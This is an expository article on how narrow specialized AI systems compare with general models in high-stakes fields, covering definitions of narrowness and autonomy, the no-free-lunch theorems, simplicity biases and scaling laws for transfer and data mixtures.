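# Narrow Specialized Systems and General Models in High-Stakes Use

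## Kinds of narrow and general system

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system, or specialist, does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, ranking web pages or forecasting the weather. A general model can do many tasks, from translating a contract to describing an X-ray, without being rebuilt, because its developers trained it on a broad range of data. Medicine, weather forecasting, finance and transport relied on specialists for decades. General models now do a good deal of the same work, better than specialists in some fields and worse in others.

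The comparison matters most in high-stakes deployment, where one error can cause death, injury, a large loss or the denial of an important right. People who disagree about whether general models will come to dominate there, or whether specialized systems will keep their place, may agree on the evidence but define their terms differently. One person calls a system narrow because of the data it was trained on, another because of what its operator lets it do. People also use "dominate" in different senses.

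### From pretraining to agents

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors, so nobody writes the resulting rules by hand.

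Training a general model starts with pretraining, in which developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. They train a large language model, the kind that produces text, to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) estimates that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can pay that, so most people who want an AI for a particular job start from a model that someone else has pretrained.

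Northeastern University's *Context Matters* (2026) examines one such job, invoice coding, which means deciding which of a company's accounts to charge for each line of a bill. The older method was to train a model only on past invoices that clerks had already coded. Such a model treats words as arbitrary symbols. If its training data show apples and pears charged to a certain account, it cannot connect grapes to that account, because nothing in the invoices marks all three as fruit. A pretrained language model has learned that connection from a broad range of text. It lacks the customer's account numbers and local habits, but developers can supply these in several ways.

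An adapted general model is a general model that developers have specialised by further training, retrieval, instructions or tools. The cheapest method is to write instructions and a few examples into the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. In retrieval, software searches an outside collection for relevant material, such as the five most similar past invoices, and adds it to the prompt. Fine-tuning does change the weights, by continuing the training on data from the target task. It can pick up patterns too subtle to put into instructions, but too much of it can erase general abilities the model had, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", mainly to get a model that is faster and cheaper to run. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers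 have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way on as few as 1,000 of a teacher's outputs.

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal. Developers usually make one by connecting a model to tools, such as a web browser, a file store or a calculator, and running it in a loop. The model selects an action, and the software performs it and adds the result to the model's input for the next choice. An agent that processes invoices might look up the vendor's code, consult the customer's tax rules and then check that the charges add up to the total.

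A model is distinct from the system built around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. Limits on what users can do may come from the model or from the rest of the system.

Northeastern University concludes from the invoice case that specialised AI normally builds on general models rather than competing with them. This is persuasive for work that depends on language and everyday knowledge. But the case covers only one office task, and whether training on a wide range of text helps a model work with gridded air pressure data is a separate question.

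### Four senses of "narrow"

A system can be narrow in its training data. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, is an especially clear example because it uses no text or photographs, either in training or as input. *GraphCast* (2022) describes training sets built from ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of the global atmosphere from 1959 onwards. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) reports that the model's small version has 36.7 million adjustable numbers and was trained on data from 1979 to 2015. It takes in two snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart and returns one for six hours later. The returned snapshot covers temperature, humidity, wind and a few other quantities at 13 pressure levels, plus conditions at the surface. To forecast further ahead, users feed the output back in as input.

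A system is narrow in ability if it can do only a few tasks well, whatever data it learned from. Such systems are often trained on narrow data, but a small model distilled from a large one can be narrow in ability even though the large model learned from very broad data. Training on narrow data can also produce more than one skill. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because models of protein structure can also predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind and design new peptides. An influential scheme by Morris and colleagues, summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), classes protein structure prediction as narrow. Neither classification is wrong; they differ because a two-way split has no category for a system with a dozen related skills.

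Such cases are better described by their degree of generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a scale of generality from 0 to 5. A system at level 1 has mastered a single task, such as one game, but cannot transfer the skill even to closely related tasks. Level 2 covers a family of tasks with a common structure, level 3 covers several domains that require different mental abilities, level 4 covers most human cognitive work, and level 5 covers all of it.

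An interface is narrow when outsiders can ask the system for only a few things. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) uses this measure instead of the more common one, which counts a system's purposes. The paper gives the example of a JSON serialiser, a small routine that converts data into text for storage or transmission. Countless applications use one, so counting purposes would rank it among the most general software ever written. Counting the tasks that users can request classifies it as narrow, though the paper acknowledges that this definition is not fully rigorous. A single text box can accept any request, so whoever does the counting must still decide where one task ends and the next begins.

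Permission, finally, is what an operator, a contract or a regulator allows a system to do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared a diabetes app, UpDoc, only to give adults with type 2 diabetes instructions on their insulin under a clinician's treatment plan, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The company says that the app uses large language models. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm computes the dose. This is an example of bounded use, which means a deployment whose inputs, outputs and permitted actions are limited in advance, regardless of what the model inside could do.

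The four senses come apart when one applies them to particular systems.

| System | Training data | Ability | Interface | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model (GraphCast) | Narrow: atmospheric records | Narrow: the next state of the atmosphere | Narrow: two snapshots in, one out | Not fixed: users decide what to do with a forecast |
| Clinical assistant built on a language model | Broad | Broad | Wide: free-text questions | Narrow: it may advise, and a clinician decides |
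| Language model locked into one approved function (UpDoc) | Broad | Broad in the model, narrow in the app | Narrow: health logs and insulin instructions | Narrow: one function, under a clinician's plan |
| Open-ended agent | Broad | Broad | Wide | Wide: any action its tools allow |

The clinical assistant, the insulin app and the agent could all run on the same language model. They differ in their software and rules, which an operator can change quickly (for an approved device, with the regulator's agreement). GraphCast's narrowness is harder to change. Its weights were not trained on language, so no change of settings would turn it into a chatbot.

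EU law classifies AI models by ability. The AI Act, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) quotes it, covers models that display "significant generality", however their makers bring them to market. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetical operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The guidelines still exclude a model above that training threshold if it is specialized and lacks broad abilities, and their examples include models for weather forecasting and transcription.

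Adapted general models are difficult to classify. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* still treats a general model as general-purpose after it has been fine-tuned for one prediction task. A hospital that buys the same product may well call it specialised medical AI. If the product then outperforms both an unadapted general model and a classifier trained only on scans, the result can be cited in favour of either narrow or general systems. Any comparison between "narrow" and "general" systems therefore needs to state whether the narrow system started from broad pretraining.

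### Breadth is not autonomy

Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without human direction, and it varies independently of breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also score it from 0 to 5, adapting the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 2, a person must stay engaged and ready to take control. At level 3, the system does most of the work but depends on a person for critical decisions. At level 4, it operates without human involvement under limited conditions.

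Two researchers rated four systems on both scales. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, since driving is a bundle of related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot of 2022, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality because it could discuss almost anything but acted only when a user typed a prompt. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools gets 3 for both. The scores are judgements, not measurements, and current agents work unaided for far longer than the older language models rated here. Even if the exact scores are off, the car is more autonomous and less general than the chatbot.

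Other writers also distinguish autonomy from generality. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, classes self-driving cars as narrow systems, although they steer through traffic on their own. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of an essay against building AI that could replace people, describes an auction-bidding bot as autonomous but not general, and a small language model as general but not autonomous.

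Claude 3.5's higher autonomy score comes partly from its tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have a very different profile depending on the tools and surroundings developers give it. They also consider how much a system's actions can affect. Even if the calculation is identical, a financial program that recommends trades differs greatly from one that executes trades worth millions of dollars, and a medical program that suggests a diagnosis differs from one that delivers treatment through a connected device.

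Breadth and autonomy are connected. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, argue that operating autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills, so a collection of narrow tools would be less likely to escape human control. This is plausible for an agent that has to handle whatever comes up in an office or on the internet. The argument is weaker for settings with a stable structure, and driving is a counterexample.

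### What "dominate" can mean

General models are most commonly said to dominate a task when they make fewer or smaller errors on it than specialized systems do. Michaud and colleagues used roughly this sense when they wrote that the most competent systems in any particular domain are now general ones. Their examples, mathematics and coding, fit the claim well, but two examples can't support it if it is taken literally to cover every domain. Accuracy is also harder to establish than rankings suggest. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests and how they perform in practice. An average score can also conceal an error that is too rare to change the average much but serious enough to decide whether anyone may use the system.

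Dominance may instead mean a larger share of the decisions made. The dominant system in this sense need not be the better one. A hospital may use a general model for thousands of routine questions because its staff already have it open, while a more accurate specialized system has not yet been approved or costs too much to install.

Systems also differ in who or what has authority over the final action, meaning whose output takes effect without anyone else's consent. In the insulin app, the language model may conduct every conversation with the patient, but it has no authority over the dose, which the algorithm computes from the clinician's plan. Many high-stakes systems keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews and approves each action before it happens. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can turn this approval into a formality,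 so that the software in effect determines the action even though a doctor has formal authority. Finding out who or what has authority in practice would require looking at how often the doctor overrules the software, and whether the doctor does so when the software is wrong.

Whether specialists can keep pace with general models matters a great deal to people who want AI kept to narrow tools. Many of them speak of "tool AI", AI meant to stay under human direction, though they differ on whether it must be narrow, must lack autonomy or need only be controllable. Keep The Future Human argues that such tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. If specialists keep pace where errors are most serious, users give up little by keeping to narrow tools. If they fall behind, every hospital or bank that keeps to them makes more mistakes or spends more money, and its competitors have a reason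 to abandon the policy. The policy's safety benefits also depend on which sort of narrowness it requires. Michaud and colleagues hope for benefits such as fewer dangerous capabilities and systems whose properties are easier to verify, and these come from narrow ability. An operator who puts a general model behind narrow permissions can keep its accuracy, but the dangerous capabilities remain in the model, and safety depends on the restrictions holding.

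## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Some researchers defend specialised systems by citing the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s that people usually summarise as "no learning method is better than any other across all problems". If that is right, a system good at forecasting the weather must do worse on other problems, and each field seems to need its own system. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) cite several papers that argue this way, but they reject the inference.

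A learner here is any fixed rule that takes labelled examples and returns predictions for new inputs. The theorems concern a learner's inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to one pattern over others that fit the same data equally well.

### Eight bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea using bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is tasty or not. Their learner tastes six kinds, but suppose instead that it tastes five and has to predict whether the other three are tasty.

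The three untasted kinds can turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and the five tastings are compatible with all eight. Suppose all eight are equally likely. Whatever the learner predicts for a given kind, it is right in four of the eight cases. Over three kinds and eight cases, it makes 24 predictions and gets 12 right. This holds both for a rule that always answers "tasty" and for the most elaborate neural network.

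Now suppose that one of the three features always matches tastiness, but the learner does not know which. The table shows each feature, and tastiness, as 0 or 1.

| Temperature, colour, smell | Tasted? | Taste copies temperature | Taste copies colour | Taste copies smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
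| 100 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three right-hand columns already differ in the tasted rows, so a learner that looks for a feature to copy will find the right one for each column and get all nine remaining predictions right, three per column. Any other choice of five kinds would work too, because any two features agree on only four of the eight kinds.

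A learner with a different bias does badly in the same restricted world. One that predicts whichever outcome was more common among the five tastings will answer 0 every time and get two of the nine right. The two learners do equally well on average over all possible labellings, but the copying learner does better in the restricted world because its bias matches that world's structure.

### Three theorems

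The count of 12 in 24 is a small case of a general result. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, measures off-training-set error, which is the error on inputs that did not appear among the training examples. Take a finite set of inputs and outputs, and score each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0. In the notation of Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, the theorem is that the sum

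Σ_f P(C | f, m)

has the same value for every learning algorithm. Here f is a target function (one complete labelling of the inputs), m is the number of training examples, C is the off-training-set error, and the sum runs over every possible f. With two labels, the average error is 1/2 for every algorithm.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a counting proof in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If there are n inputs, m of them already observed, and k possible labels, then exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations. For any unobserved input, each label occurs in exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions, or 1/k of them, so the observations don't favour any label.

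The result depends on how one scores errors. Wolpert (1995) points out that under other scores, such as squared error, some algorithms do better than others even without assumptions about the target. For example, guessing near the middle of the range avoids the largest penalties. Forecasters often score temperature predictions by squared error, so the strict theorem does not apply to those predictions. But this kind of advantage comes from cautious guessing and does not depend on the training data.

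In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a matching theorem for search, the task of finding an input that gives a function a high or low value, such as the cheapest delivery route. A search algorithm tries one input at a time and uses the values so far to choose the next. As Wolpert restates the theorem in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), every algorithm has the same expected performance after m distinct trials when that performance is summed over all possible functions. This holds for any measure of performance based on the values found. On average over all functions, an algorithm that heads downhill in search of low values does no better than one that heads uphill. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists continuous spaces and problems of co-evolution as exceptions.

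A 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David gives a version of the theorem whose statement does not average over problems. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald present it, any learner for yes-or-no questions that has examples of at most half the possible inputs will have an expected error of at least 1/4 over all inputs on some task, although another learner makes no errors on that task. The 1/4 comes from the same kind of count as before. Averaged over all labellings, the learner mislabels half of the inputs it has not seen, or at least a quarter of all inputs, and at least one labelling must be as bad as the average. The learner that makes no errors can be a program that outputs the correct labelling for that one task whatever the data.

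### From the theorems to separate systems

To conclude that each field needs its own system, one must also assume that the problems people care about resemble a uniform draw from all possible problems, that success in one field reduces accuracy in another, and that a field can get the bias it needs only from a separate system built for it.

Uniformity is a very strong assumption. In the oatmeal example it means that five tastings, or even seven, carry no information about the next bowl. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an early critique that calls this a universe "in which learning is impossible". Specialized systems would have no advantage in such a universe, since even a model trained only on weather records could do no better than guess.

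Wolpert uses the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms and does not believe that the world is uniform. He replies to critics that pointing this out does not tell anybody which learner to use. He also averages over priors, which are probability distributions over target functions, and gets the same tie. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that this is the same uniform assumption applied to priors. If every probability p of a binary event is equally likely, the expected probability is ∫₀¹ p dp = 1/2, the same as a coin toss. Schurz is right about the arithmetic, but this does not refute Wolpert's practical point that someone who prefers one learner to another has to say what structure in the world the learner exploits.

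A learner can also succeed in one field without losing accuracy in another. The losses that balance its gains fall somewhere among all possible labellings, and nearly all of those look like noise. The copying learner succeeds in all three columns of the table, but it fails where, for instance, the three untasted bowls all break the pattern of the first five. Similarly, one model could do well on X-rays, tax law and air pressure, and do badly only on problems that nobody will ever pose. The textbook theorem proves that every model, general or specialized, fails on some task, but it doesn't show whether a hospital will ever encounter that task.

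The last premise rests on confusing a training method with a finished predictor. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate patterns to choose from. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the training data. With F candidates and n independent examples, its expected error is at most √(ln F / 2n) above that of the best candidate in the set. A hospital and a bank can both use this algorithm if each gives it a suitable set of candidates. A general model can similarly take in knowledge of a field through fine-tuning data, retrieved documents or instructions. The theorems imply that some bias must come from outside the data, but they don't limit how many fields one system can serve.

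### Structure that real data share

Whether one bias can suit many fields depends on how much the fields have in common. Goldblum and colleagues argue that the fields share a lot, and they measure this with Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. A very short program can output a million alternating zeros and ones, but a million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of results. There are few short programs, so fewer than one string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself.

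A uniform draw from all possible data sets therefore nearly always produces data that no program can compress much. Goldblum and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own for such data. Give n inputs random labels from C classes. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c).

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct labels, and ln C is the penalty for pure guessing. K(p) is the length of the classifier in bits and c is a small constant. The formula means that a classifier can beat guessing on random labels only by storing answers in its program. With a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier 10,000 bits long can improve on guessing by about 1 per cent.

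A classifier that predicts labels well can also be used to store them in fewer bits. The researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of most of the data tables they tried, and of two standard collections of small photographs, to well below the size of a plain listing. This rules out, with very high confidence, that these real labels were drawn uniformly at random.

The researchers also tested convolutional networks outside the field they were developed for, which was photographs. These networks are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. The researchers took tables from several fields, including clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, so neighbouring pixels had no particular relation to each other. Small convolutional networks still learned to classify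 the rows. The researchers calculated a theoretical limit on the networks' error from how far the trained networks could be compressed. This limit was close to the actual error, so a preference for simple solutions accounts for most of the networks' success.

This is good evidence that a misplaced bias need not prevent learning. But the experiment compared the networks with a theoretical limit rather than with the best methods for tables, which could still be considerably more accurate on the same rows. It is therefore weak evidence that one design suits everything.

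Language models also have a bias toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned to each one. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence grew longer, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. Some of this bias is present before training, since untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random weights, produced repetitive sequences far more often than irregular ones.

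The match between networks and short programs is imperfect, as acknowledged in the same paper. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it cannot run some short programs that take many steps.

### The cost of choosing a learner

Fields also differ, and a developer may still need to choose a learner for each. The choice can be automatic: train all the candidates, test them on cases kept out of the training data, and keep the best. One might worry that, with enough candidates, a bad one would pass the test by luck. A standard bound shows how small that risk is. With M candidates and n test cases, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that no candidate's true error exceeds its test error by more than

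√((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 test cases and a probability of 95 per cent, the bound is about 2.2 percentage points. A million candidates would raise it only to 2.9, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For an extreme case of 100 million models and 20,000 test cases, the formula used by Goldblum and colleagues gives 2.4 points at 99 per cent probability, although their paper reports 3.4.

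A single automatic procedure can thus pick different learners for different fields with little loss of reliability. The candidates may include specialists, general models and mixtures of the two. In one experiment, researchers combined a small vision network, which does well on small collections of photographs, with a large one, which does well on large collections, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination did well on both small and large collections.

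The bound has limits that matter in high-stakes work. It holds only if the test cases are drawn independently from the population that the system will later serve. For a rare disease, 10,000 labelled cases may not exist. The best of the candidates tested may still be poor. A margin of two percentage points can also be too coarse, because the bound cannot distinguish a system that makes a fatal error once in 1,000 cases from one that never does.

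Wolpert's theorem also applies to selection on held-out data. Cross-validation, the usual form, keeps the candidate with the lowest held-out error, while "anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the highest. Averaged over all target functions, the two do equally well. Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, used numerical examples to argue that this result matters in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that, for any given set of candidates, cross-validation converges on the best of them and anti-cross-validation on the worst.

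These results are compatible. If a very large set of inputs has random labels, cross-validation still finds a candidate close to the best, but all the candidates are wrong about half the time, so the best is hardly better than the worst. Selection helps only if at least one candidate already suits the problem.

### Simplicity is also an assumption

Goldblum and colleagues avoid the theorems' conclusion by assuming that short programs are more likely than long ones to describe the world. Wolpert had already objected to an earlier reply of this kind. He argued that the theorems themselves would lead one to expect a method that prefers short programs to do well under a prior that favours them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a similar point about learning theory in general. If a set of candidate patterns is good, there is reason to trust an algorithm that uses it, but whether the set is good is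 a separate question. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that no such set has an absolute justification.

"Simple" is also hard to define. Ebtekar and colleagues consider functions on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around to 0 after 18. Suppose a function is observed to map 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit these observations, but the first maps 0 to 0 and the second maps 0 to 9. Most people find the cubic contrived. Yet each function belongs to a family of only 361 members, so family size gives no reason to prefer either, and one could devise a programming language in which the cubic has the shorter program.

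The obvious defence of preferring simplicity is that it has worked so far. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the uniform assumption absurd for the real world, because someone who has seen only black ravens does not think the next one is just as likely to be white. They also report the objection, going back to the philosopher David Hume, that trusting induction because it has worked is circular.

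Ebtekar and colleagues turn this objection into a theorem about learning to learn. They treat each past problem as a training example and the next problem as the thing to predict. As before, however many problems one has solved, each possible next problem follows in an equal share of the remaining cases. The same reasoning applies to evolution. If the first creatures had been a uniform sample of all possible functions, those that survived three days of tests would do no better than chance on the fourth. In reply to Goldblum and colleagues, they ask, "low complexity relative to what, and why".

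Their own answer starts from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts with a weighted mixture of all computer programs and gives short programs more weight. If a program has weight w, the mixture's total loss on any data exceeds that program's loss by at most log(1/w). A program of 1,000 bits has a weight of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the mixture's total loss is at most about 1,000 bits higher than the program's, no matter how much data there is. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever finish.

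The 2026 paper instead counts a program as short if it is short for someone who can already consult stored information, such as the internet and the files on a computer. Its main theorem limits how much better any rival can predict than a learner with this access. Up to a constant, the rival's advantage is at most the information about the data that its code contains and the stored information lacks. So no available rival could predict much better, though the theorem does not guarantee that the learner's predictions will be accurate.

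The theorem implies that, in this idealised setting, a specialist can lead by a wide margin only if it contains information that the general learner lacks, such as a hospital's private records or an engineer's knowledge of how a sensor drifts. If the general learner has the same information and unlimited computing power, most of the lead disappears. But real models have limited computing power, and a specialist with the right structure built in may need little computation to find what a general learner could find only by a very long search. Ebtekar and colleagues say the evidence that current AI systems resemble their ideal is preliminary.

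### Bias has to fit the problem

What survives all this is a condition on fit. Wolpert's 2020 chapter expresses it as a formula for search, and a similar one holds for learning. The probability that an algorithm reaches a given level of performance is

Σ_f P(f) × D(f),

where P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f and D(f) is the probability that the algorithm reaches that level on it. An algorithm does well if it suits the problems that actually come up. The number of fields those problems come from does not appear in the formula.

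A specialized weather model that makes false assumptions about the atmosphere can therefore lose to a general model with better assumptions. A small network designed for the geometry of the globe can also beat a general model whose biases come from text. The theorems do not imply that general models must lose to specialists in any important field, or that a large enough general model must win in all of them. Broad training is one way to give a model a bias, and only experiments can show whether a bias learned from text and photographs works as well on air pressure or DNA data as it does on contracts.

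## How broad training changes performance on one task

A hospital can rarely get as much data about its own task as it would like, while text and pictures about everything else are plentiful. To find out what the plentiful data are worth, researchers train many models on different amounts and mixtures of data and fit formulas, known as scaling laws, to the errors. The best-known one describes language models:

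L = E + A·N^(−a) + B·D^(−b)

L is the loss, here the cross-entropy when the model predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of weights (parameters) in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

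Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted this formula in 2022 for a language model called Chinchilla. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) repeated the fit and got 0.348 for a and 0.366 for b, compared with the original 0.339 and 0.285. With ten times the data, the third term shrinks by a factor of 2.3 under the new value of b and 1.9 under the old one. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data points from the published graph and found that the uncertainty about how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data was more than forty times what the 2022 paper had reported. Both rechecks support the main result, that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate.

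If a hospital has only one archive of records, D is fixed, so a larger model lowers only the second term and the loss never falls below E + B·D^(−b). The formula also treats all tokens the same, so it cannot predict what happens when the hospital adds text about chemistry or tax law to its archive.

### Pretraining as extra task data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, gave an early answer by converting pretraining into units of task data. They trained transformers to predict code in the programming language Python. Some models started from scratch, with random weights, and others had first learned from English text. The researchers then worked out how much more Python a from-scratch model of the same size would need to match each pretrained one. For this amount, the "effective data transferred", they found that

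D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β,

where D_F is the amount of Python available for fine-tuning, in characters. For transfer from English to Python, k was about 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 140 million characters, so the English text is worth nearly 500 times as much Python as the developer has. The paper reports a multiplier of about 1,000 for this case, read from the curves, so the fit is rough. With ten times as much Python, D_T rises by only 50% and the multiplier drops to about 70, so pretraining helps most when task data are scarcest.

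Pretraining also changes what a developer gains from a larger model. When the researchers kept the amount of Python code small and enlarged the models, those trained from scratch stopped improving, as the scaling law predicts, but the pretrained models kept getting better. Making the pretrained models ten times larger helped about as much as giving them 100 times more Python code.

The formula holds only while task data are scarce. Models with one million parameters, trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, did better without pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", suggesting that pretraining had fixed the weights in a form that suited English and adapted poorly to code. They did not search for training settings that might have fixed the problem, and they thought that large models might behave differently. They fitted their coefficients to results from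 one target language and from models much smaller than today's.

### What the Bitter Lesson is about

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that search and learning, two AI methods that can exploit ever cheaper computing power, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search and learning from self-play did the same in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, trained networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

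In Sutton's essay, "general" describes a method, and most of the winning systems he cites performed a single task. The chess machine could not play Go, and a speech recogniser cannot read an X-ray. The weather model GraphCast also fits his argument, since it learned from data with a great deal of computing power, but it forecasts only weather. None of the essay's cases compares a product that does many tasks with a product that does one, so the essay does not show that general models will replace specialists.

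Sutton also leaves some room for built-in structure, noting that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain other assumptions about images. His argument also depends on computing power getting cheaper, which helps less when data are the bottleneck. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, could make its own Go data by playing 140 million games, but developers cannot generate new cases of a rare disease that way. When task data cannot grow, pretraining can use more computing power on other data. This makes Sutton's argument more applicable to general models, but only to the extent that the other data help.

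### Data that help and data that interfere

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tried to measure which kinds of training data help with which tasks in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*. They studied 52 openly available language models, with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, whose developers had published the make-up of their training data. They sorted the data into eight domains (books, code, encyclopedias, law, mathematics, questions and answers, science and the web) and compared the models on 11 benchmarks (standard sets of test material).

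In their law the data exponent depends on the mixture. For each benchmark it works out as

b + Σ_k u_k γ_k,

where u_k is the share of domain k in the training data and γ_k is a coefficient fitted for that domain and benchmark. A positive coefficient means transfer: the loss falls faster as data increase. A negative one means interference.

| Training data | Benchmark | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
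| Mathematics | HumanEval (short Python programs) | +1.34 |
| Code | IFEval (following instructions) | +0.88 |
| Code | HumanEval | +0.47 |
| Science | ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | −0.54 |
| Encyclopedias | HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | −0.76 |

Knowing the mixture greatly improved the predictions. On HumanEval, model size and total data explained 41 per cent of the variation among models left out of the fit, and adding the mixture coefficients raised this to 92 per cent.

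A separate comparison covered models whose developers had deliberately left something out of the training data. The exponent for HumanEval was 0.45 with the full mixture and 0.18 without code. To halve the part of the loss that more data can remove, a developer would need about 4.7 times as much data with the full mixture and 47 times as much without code. HumanEval tests coding, so this large difference mostly confirms that a model needs relevant data. The coefficient for mathematics is better evidence that data from outside a task's own subject helps.

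Some domains improved performance more together than separately, especially code with science and code with mathematics. Similarity of subject does not explain this, because code and science texts are less alike, by the researchers' measure, than web pages and books, which produced no such extra gain.

All these estimates are observational, because the researchers studied models that other people had built. They describe the coefficients as associations that do not establish causes. Two underlying patterns account for 95 per cent of the differences among the mixtures, so the effects of books, science and law are hard to tell apart. Mathematics never makes up more than a few per cent of a mixture, so the coefficient of 1.34 is a poor guide to a model trained mostly on mathematics. It is also hard to believe that science texts make a model worse at school science, and the negative coefficient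 that suggests this shrank to −0.18 when the researchers used only the larger models.

To check their law, Hamidieh and colleagues trained their own models on the mixtures it predicted would be best and worst for three benchmarks. At both sizes, 30 million and 150 million parameters, the predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst on all three. On HumanEval, the larger models had a loss of 0.72 with the predicted best mixture, 1.06 with the predicted worst and 0.87 with equal shares of every domain. But for instruction-following at the smaller size, the predicted best mixture did worse than equal shares. The law can be used to distinguish good mixtures from bad ones, at least in small models, but it is less reliable for finding the optimum.

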